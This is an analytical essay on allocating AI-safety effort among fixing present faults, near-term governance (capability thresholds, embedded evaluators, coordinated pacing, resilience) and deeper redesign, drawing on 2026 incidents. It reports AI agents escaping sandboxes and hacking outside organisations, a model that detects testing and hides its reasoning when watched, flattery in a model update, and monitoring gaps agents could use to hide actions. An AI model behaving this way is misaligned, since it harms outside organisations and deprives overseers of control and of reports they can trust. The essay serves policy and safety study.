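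Detection could also get harder, because the monitors depend on reasoning that people or other models can read. US senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about reports that changes had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit and more prone to deception (Blumenthal, 2026). His letter cites no measurements of his own. If the reports are accurate, the step that worked best in September may work less well on later models.

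### The case for repeated correction

AI systems already harm people, and better rules in three years won't help someone a chatbot is encouraging to act on impulse now. Repairing the chatbot is worthwhile whatever one believes about superintelligence. Mitigation also gives quick feedback, so funders can move their money sooner if the work is failing. OpenAI learned within days that its update had failed, whereas a funder of new institutions may wait years to learn whether they work.

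Some researchers argue more ambitiously that repeated correction may be enough to keep advanced AI safe. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the research organisation Redwood Research, considers alignment much easier than expected because people can fail many times and learn from it. He expects those failures to be survivable because he doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage, given that new models need enormous capital and improve relatively slowly during training, and that progress has been smooth. He left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. If he is right, the case for fundamental redesign is weaker too.

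The bumpers essay turns this view into a procedure for early human-level systems. A developer trains a model and audits it several times with many different methods. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier point in training and tries again. The developer releases the model only when the warning signs have gone, and monitors it afterwards. The essay hypothesizes that this process will probably end after a reasonably small number of rounds and that the resulting model will very likely be aligned. It claims only that theory is unlikely to mature in time, not that theory is useless.

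A calculation shows how much depends on the audits being independent. Suppose each audit misses a badly misaligned model one time in five and never rejects a good one, and the developer retrains until a model passes every audit. If $p$ is the share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model and $e$ is the chance that such a model passes every audit, the share of accepted models that are misaligned is $pe/(pe+1-p)$.

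| Share of attempts that are misaligned | Two independent checks | Six independent checks | Six checks with a 5% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8% | 0.006% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.6% | 83% |

A small chance of a shared blind spot cancels the benefit of the four extra checks. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 had such a blind spot, since neither the standard tests nor the user trial measured sycophancy. The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones, which is optimistic. According to the essay, adjusting a model repeatedly until it passes the same checks can select for models that evade them. A developer with excellent and varied checks might plausibly repeat the process thousands of times, but with only two or three checks, a handful of rounds could be too many.

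The Hugging Face incident supports the essay's premise that people can detect misalignment. Many of the agents wrote down what they were doing, and OpenAI found its monitors very effective when it applied them afterwards. But the harm happened during an internal evaluation, and the essay's procedure focuses on audits between stages of training and on monitoring after release. A developer who follows the procedure also needs the same monitoring during training and testing.

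### Where repairs may fall short

Leike himself says that alignment researchers are working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, also told Transformer that overseeing systems smarter than people is the unsolved part. The bumpers essay predicts that its assumptions will start to fail once systems are that capable. Existing training methods would become less reliable, and a system that understood safety research better than its testers might evade their checks in ways they hadn't imagined.

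Shapira, in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, goes much further and denies that research on the behaviour of current models will help at all. The quirks of vacuum tubes affected what early computers did, but nobody predicts what modern software will do by studying transistors. He argues that the quirks of today's models will likewise stop mattering once systems become better than people at steering events towards an outcome. This analogy is weaker than it looks, because a modern computer still runs the program somebody gave it. Similarly, how training gives a system its goals could remain important even after its quirks disappear.

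The computer scientist Boaz Barak expects future systems to be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he infers that lessons from current models will remain relevant and doubts that methods showing no sign of working now will succeed later. Someone dividing effort doesn't have to decide whether mitigation as a whole will stay useful, because some repairs should last longer than others. A procedure for shutting down a run can serve several generations of models, while a filter for one style of flattery may be obsolete after the next update.

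Developers would pay for much of this work anyway. After July, OpenAI moved staff to safety and security, used more computing power for monitoring and accepted delays to its largest planned training run. Suppose a foundation gives $2 million for a monitoring tool that a developer would otherwise have built six months later, and the tool stays useful for five years. The grant buys six months of protection, a tenth of the tool's total benefit.

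This objection is weaker where the company lacks a strong reason to act. Users liked the flattering update, so their ratings encouraged the fault. Hugging Face suffered from tests that another company ran. And perhaps no vendor feels responsible for the thousands of modified copies of an open model. Outside money can achieve more in such cases than by adding an engineer to a well-funded product team.

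A repair can also make a risky deployment acceptable. OpenAI's research workloads began to resume in August under the new controls, which were meant partly to let them restart safely. If a safeguard halves the chance of a serious incident per run and the developer then triples the number of runs, the expected number of incidents rises by half. The GPT-4o rollback had no such effect because it withdrew a product. The worry applies mainly when a developer is eager to use or sell a capability and needs the safeguard to do so.

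### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, develop this worry into an argument that safety measures can be actively dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk means that she falls from a greater height. Their argument about AI has four premises:

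1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the world is expected to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four hold, people should not provide the safety measures. The argument also applies to measures that work well, because preventing small disasters leaves more time for AI to grow before the first large one.

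Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One of them, *optimism*, rejects the first premise by claiming that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that destruction doesn't require the precision that near-perfect safety does. They add that if AI increases both safety and danger, disaster could follow even if danger gets ahead only temporarily.

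"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" uses *mitigation* more narrowly than this section does, to mean limiting the damage once a failure has begun. Mitigation in this sense is an objection to the second premise of the paper's argument, that a more powerful AI will do more harm when it fails. The paper replies that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, that lives can't be restored, and that such measures may also delay failures until AI is more powerful. It concedes, however, that the same measure can let AI become more powerful and limit the damage when it fails, just as handles fixed to a rock face help a climber go higher and also let her slow her fall. The higher climb may therefore be safer on balance.

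*Holism* takes into account more than the first failure. One version holds that people might learn from that failure, and another that the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. A third supposes that later disasters will happen whatever anyone does, so preventing an earlier one still saves lives. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can learn quickly enough and call the weighing of benefits highly speculative. They find the third version more complicated, but reply that apparent safety might attract investment and bring the final disaster forward.

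The conclusion depends most heavily on the first premise. In an illustrative model, the first failure occurs at a constant rate of $h$ per year, the damage it would do starts at 1 unit and grows at a rate of $g$ per year, and the dangerous period ends after $T$ years. The expected damage from the first failure is then

$$D=\int_0^T h\,e^{-ht}e^{gt}\,dt=\frac{h}{h-g}\left(1-e^{-(h-g)T}\right)$$

With $g$ at 0.2, the next table compares a failure rate of 0.5 with the result of a safety measure that halves it.

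| Length of the dangerous period | Expected damage without the measure | Expected damage with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| 10 years | 1.58 | 1.97 |
| No end | 1.67 | 5.00 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain and the measure triples the expected damage, but if the danger ends after five years, the measure reduces the damage. With these numbers, the break-even point is just under seven years. Cappelen and colleagues therefore have a sound argument against relying on repairs indefinitely, but not against using them to protect people until something else makes AI safer, provided there is a credible prospect of that.

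They also exempt ordinary measures, such as developing an antiviral for an infection that an AI system is about to cause, unless the measures encourage faster AI development, so their argument doesn't apply to most repairs of present faults. It is more troubling for repairs that hide small failures and keep a system in service. OpenAI's repair in early July was somewhat like this, because it removed the visible trouble and allowed the evaluations to resume, and a larger failure followed. An alarm differs from chalk because it alerts people to failures while they are still small.

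The same incident gives some uncomfortable support to the reply about learning. OpenAI changed little in response to the signs in May, but the break-in at another company led it to monitor all tool-using training of its more capable models. The September escape shows that what OpenAI had learned was limited.

### Does safety take care of itself?

Customers might demand more safety as they rely on AI for more important work, because safety is partly a matter of products working properly. Barak accepts some of this reasoning, since an agent that ignores instructions isn't much use to a business. But he argues that markets and institutions adapt too slowly to depend on, and that the technical work also takes time.

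He draws a comparison with aviation, where passengers and airlines both have strong reasons to care about safety. About one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but it took 50 years for deaths per distance travelled to fall by roughly a factor of 100. At that average pace, five years would reduce the rate by only about 37%. Software is another example. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that data is unchanged, had weaknesses, and practical attacks appeared in 2004. Many systems still used it as late as 2020.

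OpenAI's record only partly fits Barak's argument. The company reacted within days to a fault its users could see and within weeks to a break-in that became public, but it was much slower to act on the signs its own staff saw in May. Commercial pressure seems to work best once a fault is visible and embarrassing, so outside funders still have a role in finding faults earlier and getting known protections into use.

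### Signs of overspending on mitigation

Having to repeat a repair is one warning that mitigation may be reaching its limit. OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its agents in early July and again in August, and agents got out after both repairs. After the September escape, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked whether the company would apply "a Band-Aid" or find the root cause. A funder can record how long each repair holds before a similar fault returns. If the intervals aren't getting longer, the next grant might do more good by investigating why agents keep looking for a way out when they can't complete a task.

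Effort may also be wasted on detection when nobody acts on the alerts. Another detector would have added little in late May, when a team had already seen the behaviour, or in September, when a reviewer responded within minutes. Giving a staff member the authority and means to stop a run takes very little effort compared with adding a detector.

If the tests that grantees propose only replay past incidents, the money may be buying protection against faults that engineers already understand. The bumpers essay recommends having a red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, try to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes every check. Success would expose a weakness, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety.

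Applicants should also be able to say what the developer would do without the grant, and whether the repair would lead it to release something it would otherwise hold back. If few of the funded applicants can answer either question, the portfolio probably includes work that companies would have funded themselves. Some repairs also don't last long. If $9 million of a $10 million budget goes to repairs that each new model makes obsolete after six months, the allocator will need $18 million a year to maintain the same protection.

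## What near-term strategy consists of and what it has achieved

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI decided for itself which repairs to make and when they were good enough. Near-term strategy tries to settle such decisions in advance by specifying who must act, what evidence should trigger action, and what happens if they don't act. The four most prominent measures in 2026 were capability thresholds, outside evaluation, coordinated pacing, and stronger defences across society. By early December, they had produced many promises and a few legal powers. Most changes in behaviour followed incidents and came before any law required them.

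### Capability thresholds in company policies

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The developer writes its thresholds into a safety policy and tests new models against them. If a model crosses one, the developer is supposed to show that it can control the model, and to restrict the model or stop improving it until then. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode on slowing AI down, compares this to making builders prove a skyscraper is safe before they add more floors. A company that can show its model is safe loses almost no time, while one with a serious problem has to solve it before continuing.

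The main test so far is GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cyber ability, the level above "High" in its policy. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. In September it began releasing Astra to selected customers, but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The threshold probably contributed to these costly decisions, though the July break-in had already given OpenAI reasons to tighten security.

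The tests did not establish that Astra was safe. The testers told OpenAI this, and OpenAI released the model anyway. According to Rodriguez, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading that reasoning. It is fairly easy to set a threshold for cyber ability, because a model either can or can't find unknown flaws in software that billions of people use. It is much harder to say what evidence would show that the safeguards are sufficient.

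Each company also sets its own safety thresholds, evaluates its own models against them and can change them later. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

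Yet Anthropic later slowed down without the pledge. It postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January to strengthen safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The two companies' written policies were a poor guide to what they did, though two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

Thresholds can also give warning too late. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, the model already exists, and someone could steal it or it could try to escape. A developer can reduce this risk by setting the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous, but this produces more false alarms.

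Published promises may gain some legal force after the fact. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

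If California wins, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their safety promises. They will also have a reason to promise less, unless a law sets a minimum.

### Outside evaluation and audit

An outside evaluator can check tests and reasoning that the developer would otherwise assess alone. Until recently, outside teams often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms, and evaluators cannot learn either by testing only the model. Apollo, which studies AI models that covertly work against their developers, therefore wants evaluators to work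 inside companies and have access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and model architecture are generally off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.

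OpenAI's programme is narrower than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, or about two person-years. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

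The main dispute is over conversations with staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale objects that evaluators also cannot read the company's internal messages, and that employees are the ones who point out what an evaluator has missed. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the July break-in, and was one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that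 it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

The publication terms are better than these restrictions suggest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

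Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. Nonprofits that use their own funding avoid this problem, so outside donors can make evaluation financially independent of developers.

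The best evidence that outside review finds problems comes from a pilot earlier in the year, in which METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The new embedded teams have had too little time to produce a comparable record.

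Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. None of the agreements described above gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release.

The White House accord of 29 September doesn't supply that power either. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December, put minimum internal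 standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim for the board committee to meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will at least be able to see whether the companies meet these deadlines.

### Where evaluation has legal force

The European Union can compel developers to cooperate. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual sales, for example, could be fined at most $1.5 billion, less than 2% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November. Such a company would probably worry more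 about losing access to the European market.

The first test of these powers is under way. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It received their answers on 24 November and had imposed no sanction by early December, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirms only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

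Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company is still testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could punish a company after a model escapes but might struggle to demand better isolation beforehand. Article 55 of the Act may give it a stronger legal basis for that demand, because it requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. The first formal cases should show how much of a company's internal work that duty covers.

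American regulators are relying on older laws. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies. The law firm expects the agency to compel testimony and documents. The president's new "Super Intelligence Force" is considering how existing liability law applies, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the group's findings are due around the start of February, 120 days after its creation on 4 October. These laws are binding, but investigators and courts mostly apply them after something has gone wrong.

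### Coordinated pacing

Coordinated pacing means that the leading developers slow down together, by agreement or because a law requires it. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" raised the idea in July. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

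In the meantime, companies paused separately, on their own terms. OpenAI's August pause ended shortly before it released Astra. Its September pause, after another agent escaped, lasted 11 days, and it needed no outside permission to resume on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the strengthened environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

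Anthropic's delay was meant to last at least six weeks, and Amodei emphasised that no incident had caused it. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. However, smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress on security in January.

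### Why no company wants to slow down first

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to win its customers, investors and researchers. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists domestic and global competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown. Even executives who sincerely want a joint slowdown may therefore not slow their own companies down.

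A simple model with two companies shows how this happens. Suppose, for illustration, that every pause reduces risk by an amount worth 1 to each company, and that if only one company pauses, it loses business worth 3, which the other gains. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Company B pauses | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company A pauses | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| Company A continues | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

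Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other one does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race. A penalty for continuing makes pausing the better choice if it exceeds 2. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the penalty must exceed 8, so a pacing law depends on good inspection as well as large fines.

Automation may make the problem worse. OpenAI reports that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Rodriguez argues that if AI systems could do all of a rival's research, a company that paused for a month might lose several months of progress relative to that rival. In the example, doubling the lost business from 3 to 6 raises the necessary penalty from 2 to 5.

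Under the model, a company might also pause alone if the business it loses is worth less than the risk it avoids. An 11-day pause after an embarrassing escape may well meet this condition. Investors might tolerate longer delays, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the postponement, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a fuller Chinese version of its article. On the same day, however, a broker recommended the shares and the company joined a major index.

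### What a pacing law might contain

If companies signed a contract to slow down, competition authorities might treat it as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring a slowdown would remove that doubt and also bind companies that hadn't agreed to one.

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. For the first 14 days after training, they could use it only for work on safety, alignment and security. He compared these delays to control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. States could set stricter rules than the federal minimum, which would leave room for measures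 on outside audits such as SB 315 in Illinois.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on the same day to limit how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new limit. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. Altman and Brockman did not say what role government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

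Governments could instead cap the computing power that companies use to train a single model, and raise the cap slowly. Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount, so a fixed cap would still allow increasingly capable models. Amodei prefers to tie restrictions to capability, but that again requires tests that a model can't recognise, which are difficult to design.

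David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would write rules that only they can afford to follow. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a big laboratory can absorb but the makers of many small custom models can't. Amodei's answer is to apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves the exact boundary to a regulator. Sacks's objection is strong if the boundary is low, but a high boundary would exempt small models that anyone can download and modify, which safety advocates have long worried about too.

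The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture for another reason. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is watching this debate and is wary of the industry. The industry is also divided over the plan. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers, is a leading opponent of a slowdown, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*.

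### Making society more resilient

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology, would put more effort into defending society than into slowing AI development. They think AI amplifies existing dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. Better disease surveillance and more secure software would be valuable even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, so the case for them doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. Health officials, software maintainers, infrastructure operators and insurers would have to do most of this work, rather than AI companies.

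Pandemics illustrate the neglect of such defences. In 2019 a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1–2 per person per year. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations, most of which governments never carried out. Even after COVID-19, governments provided only a fraction of the money needed.

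Resilience lacks a natural trigger for action. A company has to do something when its model crosses a threshold, but a health ministry has no set date by which it must buy better ventilation, and a software team has none for replacing old code. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preventing one. In cybersecurity, insurance doesn't make up for this missing pressure. Lloyd's of London has warned that cyber losses could greatly exceed what the market can absorb, and it does not insure against severe state-backed attacks.

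The incidents of 2026 partly support their argument. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations using fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so ordinary security measures might have stopped them. The attack on Hugging Face was harder to prevent because OpenAI's agents also used a previously unknown vulnerability.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. While testing its new controls in September, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The maintainers had corrected the code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security risk, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI reported the flaw. Because the correction had gone unreleased for months, money for maintaining and distributing software might have improved safety more here than money for finding bugs.

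Cryptographers also responded quickly after Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. They formed an emergency group to review such incidents, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. The White House said on 3 December that recent discoveries of this kind did not present an immediate and widespread threat.

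Companies also use resilience as an argument for releasing AI widely. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comparing AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. The comparison supports building defences, but it is a weaker argument for releasing models before those defences exist. Most of the 2026 promises are also not binding, unlike traffic laws.

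People who expect AI systems far more capable than humans have a stronger objection. Such a system might find new weaknesses faster than defenders could repair them, and neither vaccines nor better passwords would make it pursue what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise, since they consider the warnings of AI-caused extinction sincere but mistaken. Both sides can still support better defences against misuse by people, but they disagree about how much danger would remain afterwards.

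| Measure | Time to effect | Main dependency | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Weeks after a model crosses one | The developer's willingness to bear the cost | OpenAI paused training and limited Astra's cyber abilities, but released the model despite its testers' doubts |
| Outside evaluation and audit | Six weeks to four months for OpenAI's pilots; longer for EU enforcement | Access, and somebody with the power to act on the findings | METR and Redwood found gaps in monitoring; OpenAI reports patching those that affected production safeguards; no EU sanction |
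| Coordinated pacing | Days for one company's pause; unknown for a joint slowdown | A law that binds all leading developers | Separate pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic; no joint slowdown and no new federal law |
| Resilience of society | Weeks for a software update; years for pandemic defences | Steady funding when nothing has gone wrong | Brotli's maintainers released a fix; governments ignored most advice on pandemics |

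## Whether the middle category deserves more

There are two ways to explain why near-term strategy had achieved so little by the end of 2026. Perhaps such work rarely changes what companies and governments do, or perhaps too few people have tried it. People who want to give it a larger share of effort favour the second explanation. Their case has four premises:

1. Choices that people make in the next few years will strongly affect how developers build and use much more capable AI.
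2. Work done now can improve those choices.
3. This work receives less effort than it could put to good use.
4. The next unit of money or labour would do more good here than in short-term mitigation or fundamental redesign.

If all four claims are true, whoever allocates effort should move some of it into the middle category. Only the fourth claim compares the middle category with the alternatives, and it could be false even if the other three are true. Most published arguments cover only the first three.

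### Why scholars left a gap

Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence’s Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, attribute the gap to academic habits. Technical AI researchers and philosophers are often comfortable with speculation, so they are drawn to superintelligence, which suits elegant theory. Most other scholars work in disciplines that discourage speculation, so they study present applications and historical precedents. As a result, few people study the years in between.

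If this explanation is right, scholars neglected the field for a bad reason, and good projects may still be available. But fashion isn't the only cause of the habit. In their earlier paper on the middle range, Parson and colleagues concede that future conditions are hard to research because nobody can observe them. They suggest studying the decisions of particular actors instead: who might develop or deploy a system, what they want, and how rivals limit their options. The explanation also covers only scholars, so it doesn't explain why a ministry has nobody drafting rules on incident reports.

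The same paper describes a problem of timing, citing the technology scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, regulators know too little about its effects to control it well. By the time the effects are clear, many people benefit from its growth and resist control. Suppose that over ten years the chance of choosing the right rule rises steadily from 20% to 90%, while the chance of getting a rule adopted falls steadily from 90% to 20%. If the two chances are independent, the chance of adopting the right rule is 18% at the start and end, but about 30% after five years.

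An incident can change both numbers suddenly, because it reveals a danger and weakens the opposition. Rules that are already drafted are most useful at such moments. But Congress had passed no new AI law by early December, months after the break-in at Hugging Face, so having a draft ready doesn't guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

### The medium-term AI hypothesis

Baum's argument for the middle category starts from a dispute between "presentists", who want attention to go to AI that already exists or soon will, and "futurists", who want it to go to AI with at least human-level general intelligence. The medium-term AI hypothesis is that there is an intermediate period whose AI technology and social issues are important from both perspectives.

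In its empirical form, the hypothesis is that people in both camps consider this period important, or would if they thought about it, while in its normative form it is that they should, given what they already value. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum calls the empirical form ultimately more important, because a truce needs real people to agree. But he doesn't survey anyone, and he argues mainly for the normative form.

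Some people do hold the view he hoped for. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues that regulation based on today's observable failures would also build institutions that protect the distant future. However, safety and ethics researchers still barely engage with each other's work, so any common ground has had little effect on research.

Autonomous weapons show how the normative argument works. Presentists worry that these weapons can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Baum judged that the AI of 2020 could not do this adequately, but that medium-term AI might. Futurists have reason to care because the weapons could feed an arms race towards far more advanced AI. Both camps therefore have reason to work on rules for them.

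Baum looked for similar overlaps in four areas and found the clearest support in governance institutions, because they last. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change dates from 1988 and is still active. The United Nations Security Council has kept the same five permanent members since 1945, although they arguably no longer match the global distribution of power. An AI institution founded now, along with any mistakes in its design, could likewise survive until human-level AI arrives.

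Baum's findings were ambiguous on collective action, where each developer's interest conflicts with the interest of all. He thought states would reject an intrusive global regime and might not accept even a modest treaty. Makers of advanced chips could demand that their customers cooperate, but they might not do so because most of the benefit would go to others. Nvidia's opposition to a slowdown is consistent with that doubt. Developers might also organise themselves, as some have through the Partnership on AI, but Baum could not tell whether this would work.

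Baum left open whether corporate research towards human-level AI would make money along the way. It now does, since companies sell each new model while working on the next. This strengthens the hypothesis, because the products that concern presentists are also steps towards the AI that concerns futurists. It also makes near-term strategy harder, because regulators have to restrain a profitable business. Baum warned that AI companies might fund nominally independent think tanks to cast doubt on the risks, as tobacco companies did.

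He also found some support in the military, which plans decades ahead and already pays attention to human-level AI. Armed forces can also urge caution. A 2017 report for the US Department of Defense described reliability, accountability and similar qualities as a potential obstacle to using modern AI.

### The dead zone

Baum raised an objection to his own hypothesis. The medium term might be a "dead zone", too opaque for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. That depends mainly on whether today's methods and issues persist until human-level AI arrives. If they do, the two camps' interests overlap. If human-level AI is 500 years away, there will probably be a long stretch that interests neither camp.

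Near-term strategy mostly avoids this problem because it covers only the few years before much more capable systems arrive. Baum also points out that medium-term AI can matter greatly to the people alive then, even if it falls in a dead zone that interests neither camp. A funder who accepts this doesn't need the two camps to agree, though someone building a political coalition does.

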